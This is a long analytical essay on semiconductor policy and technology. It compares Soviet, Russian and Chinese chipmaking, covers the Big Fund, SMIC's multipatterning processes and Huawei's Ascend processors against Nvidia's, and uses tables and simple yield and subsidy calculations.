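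### Embargo or planning?

Olaf Klenke, another of the historians in the review, makes the best case that isolation was to blame. Planned economies grew quickly in the 1950s and 1960s and did well in aerospace, petrochemicals and early electronics, so planning alone cannot explain why they later fell so far behind. In Klenke's account, Western companies began to spread across borders, share suppliers and sell to the whole world, which mattered most in industries with high development costs, such as chips. CoCom shut the Soviet bloc out of this, as did the bloc's own currencies, which nobody outside it would accept. The American estimates lend his account some support, because the lag in microelectronics fell by about half in the decade when the Soviets acquired 2,500 Western machines. If the machines were the reason, a lack of them had presumably helped to create the lag.

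The argument for blaming planning rests on cases where the embargo did not apply. In the 1970s the Soviet Union bought a complete factory for plated-wire memory, an older technology useful in missiles, from a Japanese company. The plant opened in Yerevan in December 1976 with a capacity of 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million bits, under 5 percent of capacity, because Soviet metals were of poor quality. The machines worked, and the seller had supplied enough documentation to build more such plants.

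Soviet software also lagged, although anyone could buy Western programs from thousands of shops and copy them in minutes. The CIA put the lag in large software systems at five to ten years, longer than in memory chips. Poor hardware was partly to blame, but the other causes the CIA listed were domestic: low pay for programmers, duplicated work in institutes that could not see one another's results, and software makers who heard little from their users. Chip and computer plants had similar problems. Managers had to meet quotas, often at the expense of quality, and gained little by risking a new process. Design institutes sometimes produced machines that the factory had to redesign before it could build them. As late as 1987, the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* described Mikhail Gorbachev urging industry to expand the supply of chips and computers.

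Central planning seems to have held the Soviet Union back more than the embargo did. The country had the machines, and the CIA thought it was still falling behind. The embargo made those machines more expensive and left them without service, but it does not explain the output in Yerevan. East Germany depended more on outsiders because it was too small to sell 120 million chips at home, and the embargo, Soviet secrecy and a shortage of hard currency all limited its choices. Planning made its position worse, in a way that officials may have welcomed. Stokes cites the historian Joachim Radkau, who argued that the greatest harm came from the Soviet Union's willingness to buy outdated East German machines.

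### Russia since 2022

After 1991 Russia no longer had central planning and faced no embargo on most advanced civilian chips, but it still did not catch up. Its largest chipmaker is Mikron in Zelenograd, a town near Moscow that the Soviet government made its microelectronics centre in the 1960s. Asia Times traces the plan for the centre to Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, American engineers who had spied for Moscow and defected. Mikron licensed 180 nm and 90 nm processes from the Franco-Italian company STMicroelectronics. Another Zelenograd company, Angstrem-T, borrowed heavily from a state bank and bought used 130 nm equipment from AMD's Dresden plant. It left the equipment in storage for years and went bankrupt in 2019. Russia's processor designers, chiefly MCST and Baikal Electronics, had TSMC manufacture their best designs.

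On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to all of Russia. TSMC stopped supplying Russian customers soon afterwards. MCST and Baikal had designed chips for TSMC's 28 nm and 16 nm processes, and Mikron, limited to 90 nm, could not make them. Leading chipmakers had reached 16/14 nm in about 2014 and 90 nm in about 2004, so Russia's lag, measured by the best chips its companies could order, rose from about eight years to about 18 within weeks. Russia can still buy foreign chips through intermediaries in China, Hong Kong and elsewhere, but it can no longer have its own designs made in Taiwan.

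The government responded with plans that changed every year or so:

| Announced | Target | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chips at 90 nm with domestic technology | End of 2022 |
| 2022 | Chips at 28 nm | 2030 |
| 2023 | Lithography machine for 350 nm | 2024 |
| 2023 | Lithography machine for 130 nm | 2026 |
| 2023 | Chips at 28 nm | 2027 |
| 2023 | Chips at 14 nm | 2030 |

Russia's 2022 draft plan included 3.19 trillion roubles ($38 billion at the time) for the whole electronics industry by 2030. A later programme for chip equipment and materials has about 240 billion roubles ($2.5 billion) to 2030, a tenth or less of the cost of a single 2 nm plant. It is meant to replace about 70 percent of the foreign equipment and materials that Russian fabs use.

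Russia also lost skilled workers. In December 2022 Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the industry's workforce, had left and not returned. Most were probably programmers, so the figure is a poor guide to how many process engineers left, and Russia already had few of them.

The main result so far is a 350 nm lithography machine, which the Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center finished in 2025, a year late. Its partner was Planar, a Belarusian company that made lithography machines in Soviet times. American factories were making chips that fine in 1995. The 130 nm machine was due in 2026. Nikon, which had willing customers and an American machine to take apart, took six years to go from its first stepper to leading the Japanese market. At that pace, a Russian prototype finished in 2026 would be in wide use in about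 2032. Russia has published less trade and industrial data since the invasion, so outsiders mostly rely on officials and the companies for news of progress.

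## China's state chip programmes since 1990: money spent and engineers missing

China organised its early chip industry much as the Soviet Union did, with research in state laboratories and production in separate state factories. After 1978, however, it could buy complete production lines abroad. By 1985, state-owned factories had imported 24 second-hand lines for 1.3 billion yuan, according to VerWey's *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2019). Only one factory met its production targets. An American researcher who visited a Shanghai factory in the mid-1980s found it making chips 10 to 15 years out of date, with yields as low as 20 to 40 percent.

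The exception was Factory 742 in Wuxi, which made television chips on a $66 million line from Toshiba. Dai Hui (戴辉), an electronics industry veteran who wrote a history of the factory in 2024, reports that Japanese specialists made more than 150 trips there. Even so, the line missed its planned output in the first two or three years. By 1987 it was making 30 million chips a year, about 40 percent of China's total. In 1989 the factory merged with the Wuxi branch of a research institute to form Huajing, the company at the centre of the next plan.

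### Project 908

In August 1990 the government approved Project 908, a plan for Huajing to process 20,000 six-inch wafers a month with features of 0.8 to 1.2 microns. The budget was 2 billion yuan (about $377 million). The technology came from AT&T, the American telephone company whose equipment business later became Lucent. Inspectors accepted the line in January 1998, more than seven years later.

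The technology was obsolete by then. According to GAO, American companies had reached 1 micron by 1986, so Huajing's target was about four years behind the frontier when the government set it and about 12 years behind when the line was ready.

VerWey blames the delay on poor management at state-owned companies and their weak ability to absorb technology they had bought. He reports that neither American nor multilateral export controls affected Lucent's venture with Huajing.

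Huajing was losing money, and in February 1998, a month after the inspection, it began leasing equipment to a Hong Kong company run by Chen Zhengyu, the founder of a Taiwanese chipmaker. Chen turned the lines into a foundry. In 1999 the two companies formed a joint venture, with Richard Chang, a Taiwanese engineer who had worked at Texas Instruments, as its first general manager. Dai says the venture quickly became profitable. The same plant had failed under its previous managers, so equipment was probably not Huajing's main problem.

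Huajing also trained people. Dai counts more than 500 managers and senior engineers at Chinese chip companies who had worked or studied in Wuxi. Hua Hong, Grace and SMIC, which all built plants in Shanghai, recruited in Wuxi.

### Project 909

The State Council, China's cabinet, approved Project 909 in March 1996 and set up a company, Hua Hong, to run it. Hua Hong's president put the investment at 9.6 billion yuan ($1.15 billion) in an interview for *China's major foundry* (Sanford, 1997). He planned to start with half-micron chips and reach 20,000 eight-inch wafers a month by the end of 1999, but he had not yet chosen a foreign partner to supply the manufacturing process.

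Hua Hong turned down offers from IBM and Rockwell because it feared that the American government would not let them export the equipment, and chose Japan's NEC instead. The controls therefore limited Hua Hong's choice of partners but apparently caused little delay. Hua Hong put $500 million into the joint venture for 71.4 percent, and NEC put in $200 million for the rest. NEC copied the layout of one of its existing plants and staffed the new one mainly with Japanese engineers. The new plant began making memory chips in 1999, about three years after the approval.

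VerWey reports in the first part of his study that the plant opened on time, but in the second that it reached volume yields only after years of delay. The 1999 opening fits the first account better. In both parts he criticises how little the Chinese side learned, because NEC guarded even its older technology. Bringing in a Japanese workforce saved training time but left fewer Chinese engineers with experience of running the line.

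Hua Hong was also unlucky in its timing. The price of a 128-megabit memory chip fell from $18 in September 2000 to $0.99 in November 2001, and the company lost 700 million yuan in one year. It left the memory business and became a foundry. It is now China's second-largest foundry, and its most advanced process in production is 28/22 nm. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered several American toolmakers to halt shipments to Hua Hong.

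### SMIC before 2020

Chang left the Wuxi venture after some months and in 2000 founded Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) in Shanghai, initially with about $1.5 billion from mostly foreign investors. The state helped indirectly, through tax breaks and loans from state banks. SMIC paid no income tax for five years and half the normal rate for the next five, and it received tariff exemptions and a lower rate of value-added tax. It hired ethnic Chinese engineers from the United States, Taiwan and Singapore, and began volume production in 2002.

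The table compares the three plants. The lags use GAO's dates for when American companies were making chips with the same feature size.

| | Huajing (Project 908) | Hua Hong NEC (Project 909) | SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or founded | 1990 | 1996 | 2000 |
| In production | 1998 | 1999 | 2002 |
| Initial budget | 2 billion yuan | 9.6 billion yuan | About $1.5 billion |
| Feature size | 0.8–1.2 microns | 0.35 microns | 0.18 microns |
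| Lag at that point | About 12 years | 4–5 years | About 3 years |
| Source of the equipment or process | AT&T/Lucent | NEC | American, European and Japanese toolmakers |

SMIC bought machines from whichever country would sell them. In 2001, when an American licence was slow to come through, it ordered from Sweden instead. The Wassenaar Arrangement did not stop such purchases, as GAO found that the United States was the only member worried about China buying chip equipment. In 2007 Washington began letting selected Chinese companies, including SMIC, receive controlled equipment without a licence for each item. By June 2008 only one of the three approved chipmakers had received any equipment this way, according to GAO.

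In 2008 SMIC was one to two years behind American chipmakers. By 2019 it had developed a 14 nm process with help from Huawei, Qualcomm and the Belgian research centre IMEC, but the leaders had reached that node in about 2014, so its lag had grown to about five years. SMIC could still buy the equipment it needed for 14 nm during that time, which makes a shortage of money or experienced engineers a more likely cause than a lack of equipment. TSMC was then building a single plant that would cost $16 billion.

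### How the Big Fund works

Before 2014, China's central and local governments spent roughly 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) on chips in each five-year plan, or about $3 billion a year, according to an estimate by the scholar Douglas Fuller that VerWey cites. In June 2014 the government announced a larger programme. It aimed to build a world-leading industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Three months later the government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund.

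The Big Fund buys shares in companies instead of giving them grants. The largest shareholders in its first phase were the Ministry of Finance (36.74 percent), an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank (22.29 percent) and the state tobacco monopoly (11.14 percent). A separate company, Sino IC Capital, chooses and manages the investments.

| Phase | Size | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $21.8 billion | At least 60 percent for chipmaking |
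| 2019 | $29.1 billion | About 75 percent for fabs; also equipment and materials |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Large fabs, equipment, materials, probably HBM and AI chips |

The Big Fund usually takes a minority stake, and a city or province invests beside it. The South China Morning Post's *Hua Hong Semiconductor gets state backing for US$6.7 billion wafer fab* gives the figures for a plant in Wuxi:

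| Source of money | Amount | Share of total cost | Share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua Hong and a subsidiary | $2.05 billion | 31% | 51% |
| Big Fund | $1.17 billion | 17% | 29% |
| Wuxi entity | $0.80 billion | 12% | 20% |
| Lenders | $2.68 billion | 40% | None |

The Big Fund supplied about a sixth of the cost. Hua Hong kept control and had to find nearly a third of the money itself, which gave it a reason to avoid bad projects. This arrangement protects the state less when the company's own share also comes from state banks or local officials.

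The Big Fund can recover its money by selling its shares in a company once the company is listed on a stock exchange, and the memory maker CXMT has sought such a listing. The fund can also exchange a stake in an unlisted plant for shares in the plant's listed parent. SMIC announced such an exchange in 2025, planning to issue shares to the Big Fund and four other investors to take full control of a subsidiary.

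The third phase runs until 2039, so its $47.5 billion comes to about $3.2 billion a year. TSMC would spend the full $47.5 billion in about nine months at its 2026 budget of about $62 billion. SMIC, which spent between $7 billion and $8 billion a year in 2023 and 2024, would take more than six years. If other investors and lenders added money in the same proportion as they did in Wuxi, the phase could support about $273 billion of plants, but companies would have to raise far more capital of their own than they have so far. That total equals more than four years of spending at TSMC's current rate.

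### How large is the subsidy, and does it work?

A $1 billion share purchase is not a $1 billion subsidy, because the state may get its money back. The subsidy comes from the lower return that the state accepts:

subsidy = K × [1 − ((1 + r) / (1 + m))^n]

K is the investment, r the state's yearly return, m the yearly return private investors would demand and n the number of years. If the Big Fund earned 3 percent a year on its $1.17 billion in Wuxi for ten years, and private investors would have demanded 12 percent, the subsidy would be about $660 million. There would be no subsidy if the fund earned 12 percent. If the plant failed completely, the subsidy would be the full $1.17 billion.

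Public estimates mostly cover capital, and they differ on the amount. The US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that provincial and city chip funds had raised over $80 billion by 2017. Japan's METI put their budgets that year at 333 billion yuan, or $49.4 billion. Such totals may include some money twice, because local governments invested in the Big Fund and the Big Fund invested in local funds. If a city puts 10 billion yuan into the national fund, which then invests 4 billion in the city's own chip fund, the two funds' announced sizes add up to 14 billion, although the state has supplied only 10 billion. VerWey also reports schemes to inflate the value of investments.

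The planned total for national and local funds was $150 billion, which VerWey says could build "over 20" leading-edge plants. At $16 billion each, the figure he gives for TSMC's newest plant, the planned total would pay for nine. The $21 billion in the national fund by 2017 would have paid for one.

VerWey concluded in 2019 that the spending would fail to make China competitive in advanced chips, chiefly because the country lacked skilled people and faced strong foreign competitors. An earlier cut in value-added tax on chips, from 17 to 3 percent, had also missed its target, with more than half of the relief going to foreign companies.

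The Hoover Institution's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* (2023) gives more weight to state incentives and protectionist procurement, but lists them alongside foreign capital, expatriate engineers and entry into the World Trade Organization. The effects of subsidies are hard to separate from those of trade after China joined in 2001. Burns's *New fabs fuel solid growth of chipmaking in China* reports that the country's share of new fab construction worldwide rose from 3 percent in the five years before 2001 to 21 percent in the five years after, when the Big Fund did not yet exist.

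China's later subsidies seem to have worked better for adding capacity than for reaching new nodes. The 2015 industry plan called for manufacturing to be one to two generations behind the leaders by 2020. In 2019, SMIC's 14 nm process was two generations behind TSMC's 7 nm, and it fell three behind in 2020, when TSMC began making 5 nm chips. SMIC has since made 7 nm chips, but Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push* still finds much slower progress in manufacturing processes than in chip design. It also counts dozens of new fabs, many of them for older nodes.

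### Failed projects

In late 2017 Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor, which the city government backed, announced a 128 billion yuan ($18.5 billion) plant for 14 nm and 7 nm chips. SMIC had not yet reached either node. A court suspended Hongxin's right to use its land in November 2019, after a dispute with a contractor. In July 2020 a local government report put the funding shortfall at 112.3 billion yuan, which meant Hongxin had secured only about 12 percent of its budget. The company had also not completed the land purchases and environmental reports required for national support. The district government took it over, and Hongxin dismissed its staff in early 2021.

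Five other multibillion-dollar projects failed between 2019 and 2021. GlobalFoundries, an experienced American foundry, also gave up a plant in Chengdu in 2018. The building stood empty for five years until a Hua Hong company announced plans in 2023 to take it over, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zombie fabs plague China's chipmaking ambitions*.

Tsinghua Unigroup failed after years of ambitious purchases. Tsinghua University's holding company owned 51 percent of the group, which received $1.6 billion from the Big Fund. Unigroup offered $23 billion for Micron in 2015, but American national-security objections ended the bid. It then committed $24 billion to Yangtze Memory Technologies, a new Chinese memory maker. Unigroup defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and went into court-supervised reorganisation the next year. Yangtze Memory survived, and the Big Fund invested another 13 billion yuan in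 it in 2023.

In July 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency began investigating the Big Fund, Sino IC Capital and several current and former executives. Ding Wenwu, who had run the fund, lost his post. New investments stopped for some months and resumed in early 2023.

Hongxin ran out of money, but it also lacked a working process and had not finished the paperwork for national funding. Local governments had been competing to attract plants. As early as the 1990s, some had offered cheap land and subsidies, and there were allegations of fraud as officials tried to meet investment targets. KrASIA's *Semiconductor squander* found more investors than good projects in the later boom. The shortage from 2017 to 2021 was therefore mainly of capable projects, though money still constrained SMIC, which had a working business but a much smaller budget than TSMC.

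The government responded with more money. Caixin's commentary *China's Trillion Yuan Bet on the Future of Semiconductors* (2026) describes how officials broke their usual silence about chip policy at the annual legislative meetings in March. A trillion yuan would be nearly three times the Big Fund's third phase, but the commentary's title does not establish that the government has budgeted that amount.

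### The missing engineers

The earliest estimates in the table come from Peking University and are cited by Pan in *China's semiconductor industry faces a growing talent shortage*. Most of the later ones come from official or semi-official reports and appear in Tech Wire Asia's *China is fighting a chronic talent shortage in the semiconductor industry*, the Taipei Times (2023), China Daily's *Semiconductor industry to overcome challenges* and Cao's *China's chip talent pool will lag far behind the 789,000 people needed*. The lowest figure comes from DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade paper, and the highest from *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan* by Strider, a security company.

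| Year | Estimated shortage of workers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 150,000 | Pan |
| 2019 | 300,000 | Pan |
| 2022 | 250,000 (forecast) | Tech Wire Asia |
| 2022 | 35,000 | DigiTimes |
| 2023 | 200,000 | Taipei Times |
| 2024 | About 200,000 (forecast) | Cao |
| 2024 | 220,000 (forecast) | China Daily |
| 2024 | 700,000 | Strider |

Cao gives the forecast demand for 2024 as 789,000 workers, a third more than the supply, which implies a supply of about 592,000 and a shortage of 197,000. Strider's figure is hard to believe, since it would imply a supply of only 89,000 against the same demand. DigiTimes puts total demand in 2022 at 199,300, about a quarter of Cao's figure, so it probably counts a narrower group of jobs. Caixin's *Chasing Chip Talent to Keep the Boom Alive* (2024) also gives 35,000, citing Arm China and a consultancy. A shortage of around 200,000 across the whole industry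 is plausible, but the apparent fall since 2019 may only reflect differences in method.

The totals also don't show which workers are missing. DigiTimes reported that by 2023 the supply of chip designers was close to meeting demand, while wafer manufacturing and equipment still had large shortages. Chip companies were laying people off that year and hiring fewer recent graduates. A company can therefore turn away inexperienced applicants while struggling to fill production jobs.

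Yang Lei, an investor at Northern Light Venture Capital, told Chinese journalists that a competent chip engineer needs at least five years of training, at a cost of about $1 million. Training 200,000 people at that price would cost $200 billion, twice as much as all three phases of the Big Fund, though the real bill would be smaller because not every missing worker needs that much training. The delay matters more than the cost, because a graduate who joined a fab in 2024 would be fully trained in 2029 at the earliest.

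Companies and universities have tried to increase the supply of engineers. Entry-level salaries had doubled by 2023, and chipmakers were recruiting graduates from other subjects. Cao's South China Morning Post article describes new semiconductor schools at Tsinghua and Peking universities. But a manager at a training company told the same newspaper that students often thought the work was too hard and not very well paid (*China's semiconductor self-sufficiency drive needs to strengthen development of talent and skills*).

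Recruiting abroad is faster, as SMIC showed, but the 2022 American controls on work for advanced Chinese fabs have made it riskier. Many leaders of the Chinese industry studied and worked in the United States and hold American passports, including Gerald Yin, founder of the toolmaker AMEC. In March 2026 executives at SEMICON China, a trade fair in Shanghai, still reported shortages of foundry staff and said that demand for AI chips was also straining the supply of equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders admit the country lags five to ten years*.

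## SMIC and Huawei: advanced processors without the best machines

Until 2020 Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, could order its best chips from TSMC, so Huawei did not need a Chinese fab to make them. As Ahmad and Wagner (2026) recount in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process and among the first, with Apple, to get 5 nm chips. In May 2020 the United States extended its export controls to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei, and TSMC stopped deliveries that September. Huawei used up its stock and then bought phone processors from Qualcomm, whose export licences covered only chips for the older 4G networks.

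In December 2020 the Commerce Department also put SMIC on the Entity List, over alleged military ties (Supply Chain Digital, *How Illegal China Supply Chain Cost Applied Materials $252m*). The department said it would normally refuse licences for equipment needed only for nodes of 10 nm and below, and would judge other requests case by case. SMIC had no EUV machine, but it could keep buying immersion DUV machines, which were also used for 28 nm production.

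### Three processes in four years

SMIC publishes almost nothing about its processes beyond 14 nm, which it calls N+1, N+2 and N+3. Outsiders learn about them from teardowns, in which a laboratory buys a finished product, removes the chip's layers one at a time and measures the circuits under an electron microscope.

The table dates each process by the first product known to be made with it, and compares that date with the year TSMC began volume production at a similar density.

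| SMIC process | First known product | TSMC equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+1 | Bitcoin-mining chip, on sale from 2021, identified in July 2022 | N7, 2018 | 3 years (4 by date of discovery) |
| N+2 | Kirin 9000S phone processor, August 2023 | N7, 2018 | 5 years |
| N+3 | Kirin 9030 phone processor, late 2025 | N6, 2020 | 5 years |

The three-year lag in the first row understates how far behind SMIC was, because it is based on a mining chip. Such a chip is small and repeats one simple circuit, so a fab can sell it even if its process is poor. A phone processor is a harder test, and on those SMIC was about five years behind in both 2023 and 2025. In 2019, when it began volume production at 14 nm, it was about four years behind TSMC and five behind Intel, the first company to reach that node.

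TSMC made its original N7 chips without EUV, so SMIC's engineers knew that immersion machines were enough for 7 nm. N+2 is reportedly a close copy of N7, according to heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. SMIC had less of a model to copy for N+3, because TSMC used EUV for some layers of N6. Ahmad and Wagner nevertheless measured a higher density on N+3, at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre compared with 107.7 million on N6. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) finds N+3 still significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Huawei's Kirin 9000 of 2020 was a TSMC 5 nm chip, according to Tom's Hardware, so five years later Huawei was using a less dense process than the TSMC one it had lost access to.

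The lag looks different when measured by performance. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performed about as well as three-year-old Android flagships. But its fastest processor core drew 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core did 20 percent more integer arithmetic on one watt. They attribute the difference partly to SMIC's process and partly to Huawei's core designs.

### Printing fine lines with coarse light

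The finest wires in N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nm, measured from the start of one wire to the start of the next. A single immersion exposure cannot print a pitch below about 72 nm, and fabs usually stay closer to 80 nm. SMIC's upper wiring layers have pitches of 80 nm or more, so they need only one exposure, while the lower layers need multiple patterning.

The simplest kind splits one layer between two masks:

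1. The fab exposes every second line and etches those lines into a hard film under the resist.
2. It coats the wafer with fresh resist and exposes the remaining lines, shifted by half the distance between the first ones.
3. It etches again, so the film now holds both sets of lines.

The second exposure has to land exactly between the lines of the first. Suppose a layer should have lines 20 nm wide with gaps of 20 nm. If the second exposure lands 3 nm too far to the right, the gaps alternate between 23 nm and 17 nm, and wires on either side of a narrow gap are more likely to short-circuit. An EUV machine that prints all the lines at once can also place them 3 nm out of line with the layer below, but the gaps between them stay at 20 nm.

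For the finest layers, SMIC uses a method that avoids this problem. Ahmad and Wagner worked out the steps for the fins, the thin upright strips of silicon that form the transistors:

1. The fab prints temporary lines at a pitch of 128 nm.
2. It covers them with a thin, even film and etches straight down, which leaves film only on the two sides of each line.
3. It removes the temporary lines. Two thin walls remain for each one, so the pitch is now 64 nm.
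4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the walls as the temporary lines, which brings the pitch to 32 nm.

One exposure now produces four times as many lines, and their spacing depends on the thickness of the film. Small errors in thickness still show up in the wires, and the narrowest ones in N+3 alternate between widths of about 21.5 and 24 nm. The walls are also continuous, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them to length, and each cut must hit the right line. TSMC's N6 wires, with a pitch of about 40 nm, need only one doubling. An economist quoted in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) also expects more alignment errors and defects from immersion DUV than from EUV.

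Extra exposures also reduce output. Suppose a fab's immersion machines can make 4,000 full-wafer exposures a day. If a process needs 20 exposures per wafer, the fab can finish 200 wafers a day. If it needs 40, the fab can finish only 100, and the machine cost per wafer doubles. Each added exposure also requires more coating, etching, cleaning and measuring, which create more chances for defects. If each of 50 extra steps ruined 0.2 percent of the chips, together they would ruin nearly 10 percent.

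SMIC gained some of its density by redesigning the small standard blocks that engineers assemble into a chip. In N+3, for example, the electrical contact sits directly above the working part of the transistor instead of beside it. Analysts disagree about how much the transistors themselves shrank. TechInsights saw little change in their basic dimensions, according to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, whereas Ahmad and Wagner found transistor gates spaced 9.5 percent more closely than in N+2.

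Analysts disagree about what SMIC can do next. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC's next process, N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to TSMC's 5 nm process, but would be harder to achieve than N+3. Epoch AI expects N+4 in Huawei's AI processors in late 2028. TSMC began 5 nm production in 2020, so even on this more optimistic view, SMIC's lag in density would grow to about eight years.

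### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

A poor process reduces the yield of large chips most, because yield falls exponentially with area: Y = exp(−D × A), where D is the density of defects and A is the area of the die, a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer. The table applies an illustrative D of 0.2 defects per square centimetre to three Huawei dies. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, and the die counts do not subtract the unusable pieces at its edge.

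| Die | Area, mm² | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 (phone) | 140 | 76% | 505 | 382 |
| Ascend 950 (AI) | 400 | 45% | 177 | 79 |
| Ascend 910C (AI) | 665 | 26% | 106 | 28 |

Each Ascend processor in the table contains two dies, so a wafer would supply about 40 of the newer model, the 950, but only 14 of the 910C. Each 950 has 40 percent less silicon than a 910C, but a wafer of 950 dies would still provide about 70 percent more working silicon. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, because TSMC made many of the 910C's dies and Huawei expects SMIC to make most of the 950's. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also describes small dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese companies to reach reasonable yields and large volumes. Smaller dies give the packager more parts to join, and a failure at that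 stage wastes good dies.

SMIC does not publish yields. Industry insiders put the yield of its advanced chips at about 40 percent, against the usual 80, according to Hindustan Times in December 2026. If both figures refer to chips of the same size, the formula gives SMIC about four times the usual defect density, since ln 0.4 / ln 0.8 is 4.1. For a 400-square-millimetre die, a 40 percent yield would mean a defect density of about 0.23 per square centimetre. Epoch AI's assumption that 70 percent of Huawei's phone chips work gives a density of 0.26 and a yield of 35 percent for the larger die. The two estimates roughly agree, but Epoch AI's rests on an assumption and the insiders' figure does not specify a chip size. The formula also somewhat underestimates yields for large dies, because real defects tend to cluster and designers include spare circuits.

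### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei's AI processors in these years used dies from TSMC as well as SMIC. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, the single-die predecessor of the 910C, and found a die made by TSMC. The design matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the US government. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but the United States blacklisted it in January 2025, as Verdict reports. TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several 910C samples, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

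Estimates of how many dies Huawei got from TSMC vary. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports that government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million dies and that Huawei had them all. Lennart Heim of RAND estimated nearly three million, according to heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Epoch AI puts the purchases at about $500 million. If a wafer cost $10,000 and half the dies worked, that would have bought about 2.7 million working dies, which is compatible with the other two estimates.

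Two million dies are enough for a million 910C processors. At the illustrative yield above, SMIC would have needed about 71,000 wafers to make that many dies, which would take a line processing 10,000 wafers a month about seven months. The purchases therefore saved Huawei a lot of scarce capacity, and its 2025 sales of Ascend processors are a poor measure of what SMIC could make.

In April 2025 The Japan Times (2025) reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more. US export law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, which on Epoch AI's estimate would be $1 billion. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* noted that the government had taken no official action by then. Earlier and later cases show how much such fines can vary:

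| Company | What it shipped | Value | Fine | Fine as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Hard drives to Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chip equipment to SMIC, in 56 shipments | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |

The Applied Materials figures come from Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). A fine that large may deter other toolmakers, but this one came only after SMIC had received the machines.

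### Huawei's processors against Nvidia's

Epoch AI compares the Ascend 950DT, a version of the 950 that has fast memory and was due in late 2026, with Nvidia's B300. It measures speed in petaflops (PFLOPS), or quadrillions of calculations a second, using four-bit numbers. Huawei has not published a price, so Epoch AI assumed $20,000.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
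| Speed | 2 PFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB a second | 8 TB a second | 2 times |
| Price | $20,000 (assumed) | About $40,000 | |
| Speed per dollar | 0.10 TFLOPS | 0.34 TFLOPS | 3.4 times |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB a second | 0.2 GB a second | None |

Nvidia's chips are faster than Huawei's because they have larger dies, denser transistors, higher clock speeds and power limits, and better circuit design. For work that depends mainly on fetching data from memory, a buyer might get as much performance from Huawei's chips for the same money.

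The estimate that Huawei trails by three to four years is based on two comparisons. The 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022, and similar memory bandwidth. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, so the 970 should be four times as fast as the 950, but Epoch AI expects N+4 to add only 20 percent to transistor density. If nothing else improved, the 970 would need about 3.3 times as much silicon as the 950, or nearly seven dies of 400 square millimetres in one package.

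Epoch AI assumes that SMIC will not get beyond a 5 nm-class process this decade, because Chinese EUV machines will probably arrive only after 2030. It expects Nvidia's next processor, Rubin, to have 224 million transistors per square millimetre, against 113 million for SMIC's N+3 process, and Nvidia's advantage to stay at about two to one through 2030. The forecast takes both companies' published plans largely at face value, though Nvidia's later specifications are still uncertain.

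Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved the launch of its first Ascend 960, a 4-PFLOPS chip, forward by three quarters to early 2027. Epoch AI's forecast that Nvidia will be 17.5 times ahead in 2027 matches the ratio of Rubin's 35 PFLOPS to the Ascend 950's 2, but Rubin would be only about nine times as fast as the new 960. Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough processors to meet demand, so an earlier launch may not mean many more chips.

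One reason the gap may be smaller in practice is that Huawei builds larger clusters. Nvidia connects 72 processors in a rack with its fastest links, while Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed to connect up to 8,192. At full size, its rated speed would be about 17 times that of a rack of B300s. But all 72 processors in Nvidia's rack can send data at full speed at once, while data sent between distant processors in Huawei's system must cross shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how much this matters. The system it showed publicly in July 2026 had 1,024 processors and the rated speed of about two Nvidia racks. Large clusters also use more electricity and have more parts that can fail.

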